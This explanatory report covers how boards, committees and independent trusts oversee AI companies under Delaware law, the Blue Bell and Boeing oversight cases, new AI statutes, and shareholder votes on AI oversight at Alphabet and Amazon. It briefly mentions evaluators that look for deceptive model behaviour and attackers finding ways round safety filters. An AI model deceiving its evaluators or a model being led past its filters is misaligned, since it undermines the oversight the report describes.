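# How boards, audit committees and independent trusts oversee AI companies

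## How a board controls a company

A board of directors oversees a company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. In an AI company, as in any other, the board is normally the only body inside the company with the legal power to overrule the managers. It can, for example, hold back a new model or replace the person who wants to release it. Some AI companies have added an outside body, with no financial stake in the business, that chooses some of the directors. In this report, an "appointing body" is any body other than the ordinary shareholders that has the power to elect or remove directors.

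When shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who "actually gets to say no" if commercial pressure and the company's mission conflict. The answer depends on company law, mostly that of Delaware, the state where most large American companies are incorporated.

### The chain of control

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law. A shareholder with 40% of the votes who dislikes a product launch cannot cancel it and can only try to replace the directors.

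Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote by default, and the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate can be elected with a single vote. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, but they normally need cause if the board is staggered, meaning that only some seats are up for election each year. Only the board, or someone the charter or bylaws authorise, can call a special meeting between annual meetings.

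The directors in turn choose the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In its 2023 account of its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that the usual ways to hold directors accountable all depend on the shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Many directors are also paid partly in shares.

Directors have a right to see more of a company's records than shareholders do. A director may examine records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. A shareholder has to state a proper purpose under oath and can normally see only the charter and bylaws, board minutes, papers that went to the board for its decisions, three years of accounts and a few other documents. A court can order more only in narrow circumstances. If managers never bring a safety problem to the board, a shareholder will be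 unable to get most of the documents about it. An appointing body that holds a special share has the same limited rights unless the company grants it more.

Even the director's wider right is limited in practice, because a director has to know what to ask for. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board can lawfully get most of its information about the company from papers its managers wrote.

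### What committees do

Boards delegate much of their work to committees. Under the Delaware Code, a committee must be made up of one or more directors, so a panel of outside experts can advise a board but does not have a committee's powers. Within the limits of its mandate, a committee can exercise all the board's authority over the business. That could include blocking the release of a model or dismissing the chief executive. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that legally require a shareholder vote, such as most mergers. A committee's power therefore depends on the wording of its mandate, which the full board can normally rewrite.

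Stock exchanges add their own rules for the companies they list. *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), by the law firm Weil, compares those of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. Both require an audit committee of at least three directors, all independent. The committee appoints and dismisses the outside auditor, oversees the accounts, receives employees' complaints about accounting (including anonymous ones) and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Unlike Nasdaq, the NYSE also requires internal audit, in which staff check the company's own controls under the audit committee's oversight.

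The nominating committee looks for candidates and selects or recommends those who will stand for election. On Nasdaq, the independent directors can do this by a vote instead of through a committee. Both exchanges make an exception where a company has bound itself to let someone else nominate a director, which allows an outside body to appoint directors. A separate compensation committee handles the pay of the chief executive and other senior managers.

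Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq requires a risk committee. A board can create one to monitor dangers such as cyberattacks or unsafe products, but the NYSE requires the audit committee to discuss risk policy. Audit committee members must be able to read financial statements, and at least one must have financial expertise. Neither exchange requires any of them to understand machine learning. The required complaints procedure covers accounting and auditing but does not extend to an engineer's concern that a model is dangerous.

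### Independent directors can still have money at stake

"Independent" in these rules means independent of management. The board itself decides whether a director's ties to the company matter, but some ties rule a director out automatically. A director is not independent if they were employed by the company in the last three years, or were paid more than $120,000 by it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and a few other payments.

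Owning shares in the company, even a large number, does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. The NYSE explains that "the concern is independence from management", and Nasdaq takes the same view. Audit committee members face a stricter test. They cannot take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be its affiliates, which may exclude a shareholder big enough to control the company but not one with a smaller holding.

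An investor who sits on an AI company's board and has never worked for the company can count as independent, even while running a fund that holds $500 million of its shares. If releasing a new model early would raise the share price by 10%, the fund would gain $50 million if the board approved the release. A financially disinterested person has no shares or other stake in the profits, so they would gain nothing from either decision.

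Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules do not close this gap, because they cover benefits that a director receives and shareholders in general do not, and a higher share price benefits all shareholders. In a listed company, a director who passes the exchange's independence test is also strongly presumed to be disinterested in any transaction to which that director is not a party. This legal standard is much weaker than requiring a director to have no financial stake.

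The stricter test removes only the motive that comes from owning shares. A director who owns no shares may still be an old friend of the founders or owe them the board seat.

### Duties to shareholders and to the public

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for another's benefit. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts have derived an oversight duty from the second of these, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and act on its warnings. Otherwise, judges broadly defer to business decisions that are honest and informed.

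In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate what directors' duties can mean for a company with a public role. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

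A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have more room to weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both take this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

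Directors must balance the public benefit with other interests, but this duty is hard to enforce. A director owes no duty to members of the public because of the public benefit. A balancing decision stands if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict for this purpose. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

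Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $300 billion, a 2% holding is worth $6 billion. If the same company lists, $2 million of shares is enough, which is less than 0.001% of the company. Listing therefore lets much smaller investors sue, but customers and employees without shares still have no claim under this rule. The shareholders who can sue may also lose money if the public benefit takes priority.

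Anthropic has likewise written that public benefit status lets its directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone other than shareholders. This is the main argument for adding a body that appoints directors. Public benefit corporations have little track record at this scale, since the publicly traded ones that ABC News names, including Warby Parker and Lemonade, are all much smaller than the two AI companies.

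### Shares with unequal votes

Each share carries one vote by default, but a charter can create classes of shares with more votes, fewer or none. If a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million with one vote each, the founder owns 10% of the company and casts about 53% of the votes. Such structures are familiar, and in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) found a precedent for Anthropic's version at the New York Times.

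A charter can also let one class of shares elect particular directors. By default, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, and the remaining directors elected by the class can fill any vacancy among those seats. A company can therefore give a body such as a trust the legal power to appoint directors by issuing it a share that pays no dividend and carries the right to elect, for instance, four directors.

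Concentrated votes also change which exchange rules apply. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company may count as a controlled company if one person, group or other entity holds more than 50% of the voting power. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, an independent compensation committee or an independent nominating process. It still needs a fully independent audit committee and, as Weil notes, regular board sessions without managers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the company as controlled under Nasdaq's rules. If a company uses all of these exemptions, the audit committee may be the only committee that public investors can count on to be independent of the managers.

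### A board of seven

In a hypothetical company with seven board seats, the founders elect two directors, outside investors elect one and an independent trust elects four. Each director has one vote, and the board chooses the chief executive. Under Delaware's default voting rules, a quorum is a majority of all seven seats, so at least four directors must attend a meeting. A decision needs a majority of the directors present.

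| Situation | Directors present | Votes needed | Can the trust's directors dismiss the chief executive alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, everyone attends | 7 | 4 | Yes, if all four agree |
| All seats filled, only the trust's four attend | 4 | 3 | Yes, even if one disagrees |
| One trust seat empty, everyone else attends | 6 | 4 | No, they have three votes |
| One trust seat empty, only the trust's three attend | 3 | No quorum | No |
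| The investors' seat empty, everyone else attends | 6 | 4 | Yes, if all four agree |

An empty seat matters a great deal if it belongs to the trust but hardly at all if it belongs to the investors. With one of its seats vacant, the trust's side needs a vote from one of the other three directors, and those three can prevent any decision by staying away from the meeting. Neither side can dismiss the chief executive alone. The deadlock lasts until someone fills the seat and restores the trust's majority. By default, the trust's three remaining directors can fill it by majority vote.

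The trust never votes on the chief executive. If one of its four directors sides with management, a motion to dismiss the chief executive fails by three votes to four. The trust can then remove that director, elect another and have the board vote again, but this takes time. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block that faster route alone. The bylaws may also require a supermajority, a threshold well above one half. If five of seven votes were required, the trust's four directors could not dismiss anyone without a fifth vote.

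### Four questions for every case

An arrangement can look strong on paper and fail at any one of these points, so the same four questions are worth putting to every company:

- Who chooses the directors? Where a trust elects them, this includes who picked the trustees and whether all the seats have someone in them.
- What can they learn? It matters whether news of a danger reaches them before the decision or after it, and whether it can come from anyone besides the managers.
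- What can they stop? Some bodies can block a single release, some can only replace the chief executive, and others can do no more than advise.
- Who can remove them? The question covers the directors and also the body that appointed them, which a large enough shareholder vote may be able to abolish.

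## What the law expects of directors: Blue Bell, Boeing and the AI rules

For a long time, Delaware law did not require directors to look for dangers they had not heard about. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that, without cause for suspicion, directors had no duty to install "a corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. Today a board must arrange for news of such problems to reach it. Judges developed this oversight duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought after something had gone badly wrong, so its requirements have to be worked out from the cases.

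### The test from Caremark

Caremark, a health-care company, had contracts with doctors who prescribed treatments it supplied. Prosecutors treated some of its payments as illegal rewards for referring patients, and shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a settlement of that suit and restated the law. Directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. The board judges how detailed the system should be, and Allen accepted that no system would catch every violation.

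The Delaware Supreme Court put the duty into its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it in either of two ways:

- They completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so keep themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

Either way, the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke anti-money-laundering law, but the claim failed because the board had put procedures in place and received reports on them.

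Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages and its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue in the board's place must show at the start of the case, with specific facts, that too many directors cannot consider the matter impartially. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and defended the difficulty because an easier test would discourage capable people from serving. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* found that courts had nonetheless become more receptive in the preceding few years. Two cases about consumer safety contributed much to that change.

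### Blue Bell: nothing in the minutes

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders, which gave one of them grounds to sue.

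Managers had seen many warnings. Between 2009 and 2014 inspectors reported condensation dripping into cartons, open ingredient containers and poor cleaning. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The shareholder obtained the board's minutes by using the right to inspect records, and almost none of this was in them. The directors met on 29 January 2014, five days after a laboratory reported a second positive result from the Oklahoma plant, but the minutes recorded no discussion of it. In September a manager told them that a sanitation audit "went well". They met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of positive tests, and again did not discuss listeria. They first discussed it after a recall had begun.

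In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. The complaint alleged that Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time on the board's agenda to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it to the directors. The court inferred from these gaps, and from minutes that recorded no discussion of food safety, that the board had made no effort to inform itself about the most important risk in a company that sold one product.

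The directors argued that government inspectors visited regularly, employees had safety manuals, outside auditors tested the plants, and managers briefed the board on operations. Strine replied that this showed managers following routine rules, not that the board had a system of its own. Managers discuss operations at almost any board meeting, and if that were enough, he wrote, the duty would be "a chimera". For this ruling, the court had to assume the allegations were true. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020, without a trial.

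The case also bears on who counts as independent. A related claim against two managers depended on whether a majority of the board could fairly decide to sue them. The shareholder needed to show that eight directors were compromised, and the lower court had found only seven. The disputed eighth, W.J. Rankin, had started in 1981 as an assistant to the chief executive's father, risen to finance chief and retired in 2014. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. The lower court gave weight to the fact that Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. Strine thought suing someone was a much graver step than voting against them, and held that Rankin's debt of gratitude to the family was reason to doubt Rankin's impartiality. The stock exchanges' independence test for former employees covers only the past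 three years, but a Delaware judge may still count such a career against a director decades later.

### Boeing: two crashes and a settlement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the directors. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's comparison of this case with a later one, the suit could proceed because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular reports on it. Boeing's audit committee had broad responsibility for risk, but in practice it had concentrated on financial risk. Zurn also held that the first crash was a warning that the directors should have acted on but ignored. The shareholders had therefore stated a claim under both halves of the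 test.

Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, from the shareholders' lawyers, describes it as the largest such settlement in the Court of Chancery's history. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, as ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* notes, and the money went to Boeing, less up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers. According to Carrier Management, the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

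The changes to the board may have mattered more than the money. Boeing agreed to:

- keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety;
- separate the posts of chief executive and board chair in its bylaws;
- have its chief safety officer and chief compliance officer report to a board committee on aerospace safety;
- run an ombudsperson programme for five years, so that employees could raise safety concerns;
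- publish information about its safety programmes.

The ombudsperson reports to the chief safety officer, who is a manager, so an engineer's complaint still passes through management before it reaches the directors. However, that officer now has to appear before the directors' committee.

### The same company, with a safety committee

These arrangements were soon tested when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet on 5 January 2024. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. A federal audit then listed 97 alleged breaches of the rules at Boeing and its supplier, and shareholders sued the directors again.

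This time, Zurn (2026) dismissed the shareholders' suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026. Directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with extracts from the reports the directors had received and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn answered that accepting this argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It also has to resemble what eventually went wrong, so a report about tools left inside aircraft is not a red flag for missing bolts.

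That rule is sensible within limits, but some of its applications are uncomfortable. Boeing's employees were certifying production steps incorrectly, which is a legal problem as well as a practical one. A 2023 compliance report stated that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn regarded this as a continuing risk that managers were working on and saw no need for the board to step in. The directors also knew that the aviation regulator had opened formal compliance actions against Boeing, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew exactly what the actions were about, and this counted in the directors' favour. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a board is safer receiving a summary than asking for the underlying letters.

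### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Both Boeing rulings rely on a distinction between legal risk and business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier judge's summary: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may not let the company break the law, but they may take business risks, including ones that turn out terribly. A Delaware court dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because it is not a court's job to judge in hindsight how much risk a bank should have taken.

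Boeing's production targets counted as a business decision. The shareholders said the board had set a pace the factories could not safely keep, but they did not allege that the targets were unlawful, and the company had sometimes delayed them when defects appeared. By contrast, the chief executive of Massey Energy, a coal company, knowingly broke mine-safety law to save money, according to the complaint in that case, and no profit can excuse doing so.

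It is less settled whether directors must monitor a danger to human life that breaks no law. Blue Bell and Boeing were both heavily regulated for safety, so a threat to customers' lives was nearly always a legal risk too, and the courts did not have to decide whether the danger alone was enough. Zurn adopts one formula that covers a company "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a lethal product that no statute forbids, but the same ruling quotes another that refers only to obvious legal violations. It also cites a 2022 decision in which the judge knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability purely for failing to monitor business risk, but could imagine an extreme case that would.

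### If a model causes the harm

The gap matters more for AI than for ice cream, because until recently few laws told a developer what its models must not do.

Suppose a Delaware company sells only AI models. Criminals use one to disable hospital computers, patients die, and the company loses its largest customers. If its board had no safety committee, no regular safety reports and nothing about misuse in its minutes, the facts would closely resemble Blue Bell, and a shareholder would have a serious case. The directors' best defence would be that no law required the company to prevent this misuse. They could cite the 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, in which the court held that, without a statutory duty, how much effort a company puts into stopping crimes by outsiders is a matter of business risk. The analogy is imperfect because the SolarWinds attackers targeted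 the company and its customers through its own software, while here the product itself would be the criminals' tool.

Suppose the board did have a safety committee, which heard every quarter that the model sometimes helped attackers and that engineers were improving its filters. Given the second Boeing ruling, the shareholder's suit would probably fail, even if the filters had hardly improved. The shareholder would have a much stronger case if minutes showed that managers had told the directors a release would be illegal and that the directors had approved it anyway.

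None of these suits would compensate the patients' families, who would have to sue the company under other laws. The oversight duty protects the company from its directors' neglect, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. If a disaster didn't affect the developer's finances, its shareholders would have no loss to recover.

Senior managers can be liable too. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes an officer's duty to report red flags upward, mainly those within the officer's own area. A head of safety who kept an alarming test result from the board could therefore be sued, even if the directors could not be because they never heard about it.

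### What AI rules ask of boards

Newer AI laws have begun to supply the missing legal duties, and a few of their provisions deal with boards directly.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. These companies must show that they comply, either by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. Oversight goes to the board in its supervisory role or to "another suitable independent body". A company is presumed to have done enough if, among other things, it gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, and assigns someone, such as the head of internal audit, to provide assurance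 that the safety processes work. The senior manager who monitors the risks should also have no responsibility for the business activities that create them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies in full to companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that includes the internal governance practices for ensuring its staff carry it out. The whistleblower rules matter most for directors. The company must give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Blue Bell's board had no comparable system, and the stock exchanges' rules do not require one.

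New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's law closely, also requires companies to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

| Rule | What it means for the board | When it applies | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, under the AI Act | A board committee or other independent body oversees systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
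| SB 53 | Directors see employees' safety reports every quarter | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The published framework covers internal governance | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's million-dollar penalty is just 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that faces the full rules, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. SB 53 may have more effect through Delaware's law on directors' duties. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that skips a safety test it promised is breaking the law. If an employee reports this and the directors hear of it, they will find it much harder to defend ignoring the report as a business judgment, because they have been told of a legal violation. A company can avoid the problem by promising little, or by weakening its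 framework later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Does any of this produce more than paper?

Critics can point to the advice companies get from their own lawyers. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019), in *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout*, thought that any one of several simple steps by the board might have defeated the claim. After the first Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reminded directors to oversee product safety and, "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes", to document that oversight in a form that could be handed to shareholders. Boeing followed this advice. Its new safety committee met and received reports regularly, but an aircraft still left the factory with four bolts missing. Directors' own money is also rarely at risk, because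 insurers pay for the failures.

A board that receives papers can at least act on them. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident and twice more in the following week. Within two weeks the factory was inspected, and some committee members were due to take part. As people fell ill, Blue Bell's directors left the response to managers and passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. Records also let outsiders find out what a board knew, and the whole case against Blue Bell came from its minutes.

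Boeing's quick response came after the accident, though, and the reports its directors received beforehand did not prevent it. The oversight duty does much more to get information to a board than to make the board use it. The directors of an AI company could read reports for two years that a safeguard was not improving, keep approving new models, and still have a good defence in Delaware, as long as managers kept presenting a plan to fix it.

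## Where listed companies put AI oversight: Alphabet, Amazon and the audit committee

Large listed companies now have to decide which of their directors will oversee AI. They can keep the work with the full board, add it to the audit committee's duties, give it to a technology or risk committee, or create a committee for AI alone. Delaware law leaves that choice open, but a careless choice can do harm, as it did at Boeing, whose audit committee concentrated on financial risk.

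### The four options

When the full board oversees AI, the directors who hear a warning can also dismiss the chief executive. But the chief executive usually sits on the board too, and AI is only one of many items on the agenda. The arms maker Lockheed Martin deals with this by dividing the detailed oversight among committees. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that the company's full board keeps the main responsibility, while the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, a second committee covers AI in classified programmes, and a third monitors ethics training for AI developers.

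The audit committee already has independent members and the power to hire advisers, while a new committee would need the board to provide both. Visa gives AI risks to its audit and risk committee, under the board's general oversight, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures*. The danger, similar to the one Boeing ran into, is that directors who know accounts will treat AI as an accounting problem. Some advice to them encourages this. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Committees Need To Know About AI Governance* tells them to ask for concrete performance figures and make sure public statements about AI are accurate. Both steps are sensible, but they would not reveal whether a model is dangerous.

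A technology or risk committee can give AI more time than an audit committee can. Citigroup's technology committee reviews both how AI may affect the bank's strategy and what rules managers have set for generative AI, so the same directors consider how fast and how carefully to adopt it. But the exchanges' independence rules for audit committees do not apply to a technology committee, so a board could fill one with the chief executive and the investors who most want growth.

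A committee for AI alone would have the most time for the subject and the clearest responsibility, and the board could recruit members who understand the technology. Such a committee suits a company that sells little besides AI. But a retailer or a bank uses AI in hiring, pricing, fraud checks and much else that other committees already cover, and directors outside the AI committee may assume that it is overseeing all of this.

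### How many companies use each

Wenger read the proxy statements that companies in the S&P 100, a group of very large American companies, sent to shareholders before their 2025 annual meetings. Of these companies, 54% disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Of those that did, 63% named a committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% named the full board.

*Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, covers the 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, that had filed their annual reports and proxy statements by the end of July 2025. The share that assigned AI oversight to at least one committee had risen from 11% to 40% in a year. For the S&P 500, Henderson and Smith's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) found that 17% of companies had a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018,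 and that most companies had instead widened the work of an existing committee, usually audit.

| Arrangement | Share of companies | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Full board oversees AI | 20% | S&P 100, 2025 |
| A committee oversees AI | 34% | S&P 100, 2025 |
| No board oversight of AI disclosed | 46% | S&P 100, 2025 |
| Audit committee oversees AI | 21% | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 |
| Another committee oversees AI | 25% | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 |
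| Board has a technology committee, whether or not it covers AI | 17% | S&P 500, 2026 |

The two Fortune 100 figures add up to more than 40% because some companies use more than one committee. Committees for AI alone are so rare that neither study reports them separately.

Smaller companies disclose far less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American stock market. Only 8% disclosed board oversight of AI in January 2026. But a company can oversee AI without disclosing it. In a survey for the accounting firm Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly* (2025), 16% of large companies and 38% of medium-sized ones said that neither the board nor any committee had express responsibility for AI. The question drew only 60 answers, but the results suggest that many companies that disclose nothing have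 made the board or a committee responsible for AI.

The lack of disclosure is more worrying than the choice of committee. Only 9% of the 80 companies in EY's sample disclosed how often managers report to directors on AI, compared with 99% for cybersecurity. Part of the gap exists because American rules require some disclosure about cybersecurity, while disclosure about AI oversight is mostly voluntary. In December 2025 an investor committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. EY also found that audit committees were less likely than other committees to have AI in their charters. If a company names its audit committee as the overseer of AI in its proxy statement, the committee may therefore only discuss AI at its meetings, with no formal duty to oversee it.

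### The votes at Alphabet and Amazon

Among the big technology companies, Meta assigns AI oversight most specifically. Its privacy and product compliance committee oversees the development and use of AI, along with content rules and the wellbeing of young users. In 2024, the charter of the audit and compliance committee at Alphabet, Google's parent, covered data privacy, security, and civil and human rights but did not expressly mention AI.

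*AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), by the investment firm Trillium, argued that this was too vague for a company so dependent on AI. Trillium could not tell how the directors settled conflicts between Google's published AI principles and its financial goals. It asked Alphabet to add AI to the committee's stated purpose and to make the committee responsible for ensuring that managers fully carried out the principles. Trillium also wrote to other shareholders before the vote. According to Moomoo's *Notice of exempt solicitation* (2024), Trillium cited Microsoft's approach to AI oversight as a precedent and pointed to the trouble over Google's Gemini model earlier that year.

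The proposal won 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI, a network of investors that tracks such resolutions. That figure understates support among outside shareholders, because Alphabet's insiders hold shares with extra votes. Trillium reported that a 2022 proposal on disclosing more about Alphabet's algorithms got 19% of all votes but 56% of outsiders' votes, so insiders defeated it. If no insider supported it, outsiders cast only about a third of the votes that year. On the same assumptions, roughly 22% of outsiders' votes went to the 2024 charter proposal, so it would have failed even without the insiders' votes.

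Support has since fallen. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* sets out a similar request that shareholders filed for the 2026 meeting, which asked for the audit committee to formally oversee AI risks to the human rights of users and others. It got 3.73% of the vote, or about 11% of outsiders' votes by the same rough method. A proposal at that meeting for a report on how Alphabet oversees its use of data for AI got 12.21%, so investors seem more willing to ask for information than to change the board committees' duties.

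In 2024, the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a new committee of independent directors to oversee the risks that AI poses to human rights. The proposed charter would have let the committee meet employees, customers and suppliers and hire its own experts. Isaiah Thomas, a former warehouse worker who presented the proposal at the shareholder meeting, said that a computer algorithm set the pace of work and that people who fell behind faced discipline, 404 Media reported. Amazon wrote that some of that year's outside proposals "contain assertions that we believe are incorrect", according to GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting but fail*. The board recommended a vote against all 14 outside proposals. All of them failed, according to Reuters' *Amazon.com investors reject all 14 outside proposals at meeting* (2024).

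In 2025 the federation made a milder request, for an outside assessment of whether Amazon's board and committees were set up to oversee these risks. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* reports 10.27% support. Amazon has no class of shares with extra votes, so the defeat there reflects what its large investors wanted.

Those investors often consult proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend how to vote. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis, where Wenger works. In surveys by Glass Lewis, 67% of American investors said they judge AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on them. Forty-nine percent wanted the board's responsibility for AI written into a committee charter or similar document, as Trillium had proposed. The ballot results may look so different partly because votes are weighted by shares, while a survey counts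 a small fund and a giant one equally. ISS includes AI oversight, AI policies and directors' AI skills in the data behind its governance ratings, which gives companies some reason to disclose them. There is little sign so far that investors punish directors over AI. Henderson and Smith found that the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97% of votes on average in 2026, more than the chairs of nominating committees.

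### What an audit committee can do with the job

Even if Alphabet's shareholders had won, the new wording would have made the committee responsible for oversight without expressly giving it the power to stop a launch. A committee that "oversees AI risk" can expect reports. If the charter also requires the committee's approval before managers release a model that has failed a safety test, the directors can block the release.

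The committee then needs an inventory that lists every AI system, its purpose and the manager responsible for it. In a survey for Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), only 41% of 200 executives involved in AI governance said their company had a complete inventory with assigned owners. At an AI developer, the inventory should include models that only its own staff use, because someone can steal or misuse a model before its public release.

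Reporting thresholds determine which results go to the committee and how quickly. If a model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, the result might have to reach the chair within a day, while a small rise in wrong answers could wait for the quarterly papers. Managers should have no discretion over the serious cases, since the person deciding whether to report a bad result may be the one who wants to launch the model.

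Internal audit checks whether the reports deserve to be believed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide its work at an AI developer into three levels:

- tests of the model itself, such as whether its safety filters work under attack;
- checks on the systems around the model, such as who can copy it and whether anyone would notice misuse;
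- reviews of how the company makes decisions, including who can override a failed test.

Model tests give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest as people find new ways round the filters. Reviews of decision-making are cheaper and stay current longer. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss three launches between visits. It suggests checking some things far more often than others.

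The audit committee can also hire outside evaluators itself and have the findings sent straight to its chair. Developers already commission evaluations from organisations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. But when managers choose the questions, directors get answers only to those questions.

The directors should regularly meet the head of internal audit and some of the safety staff without the chief executive present. Staff can then mention things they would not put in a paper their manager will read. Investors have asked Alphabet for something similar. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) backed a proposal for an outside review of Alphabet's audit committee, suggesting better access to experts, training for directors, more frequent discussion and a way for employees to report problems to the board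 anonymously. PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a vote of 8.36% in favour.

### A failed test, from engineer to committee

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in ten days. An engineer runs 200 prompts that ask for help breaking into a hospital's network, and the model gives usable help nine times, above the company's own limit of two. The engineer tells the research lead, who has a filter added and runs the same 200 prompts again. The model helps only once, and the lead marks the test as passed.

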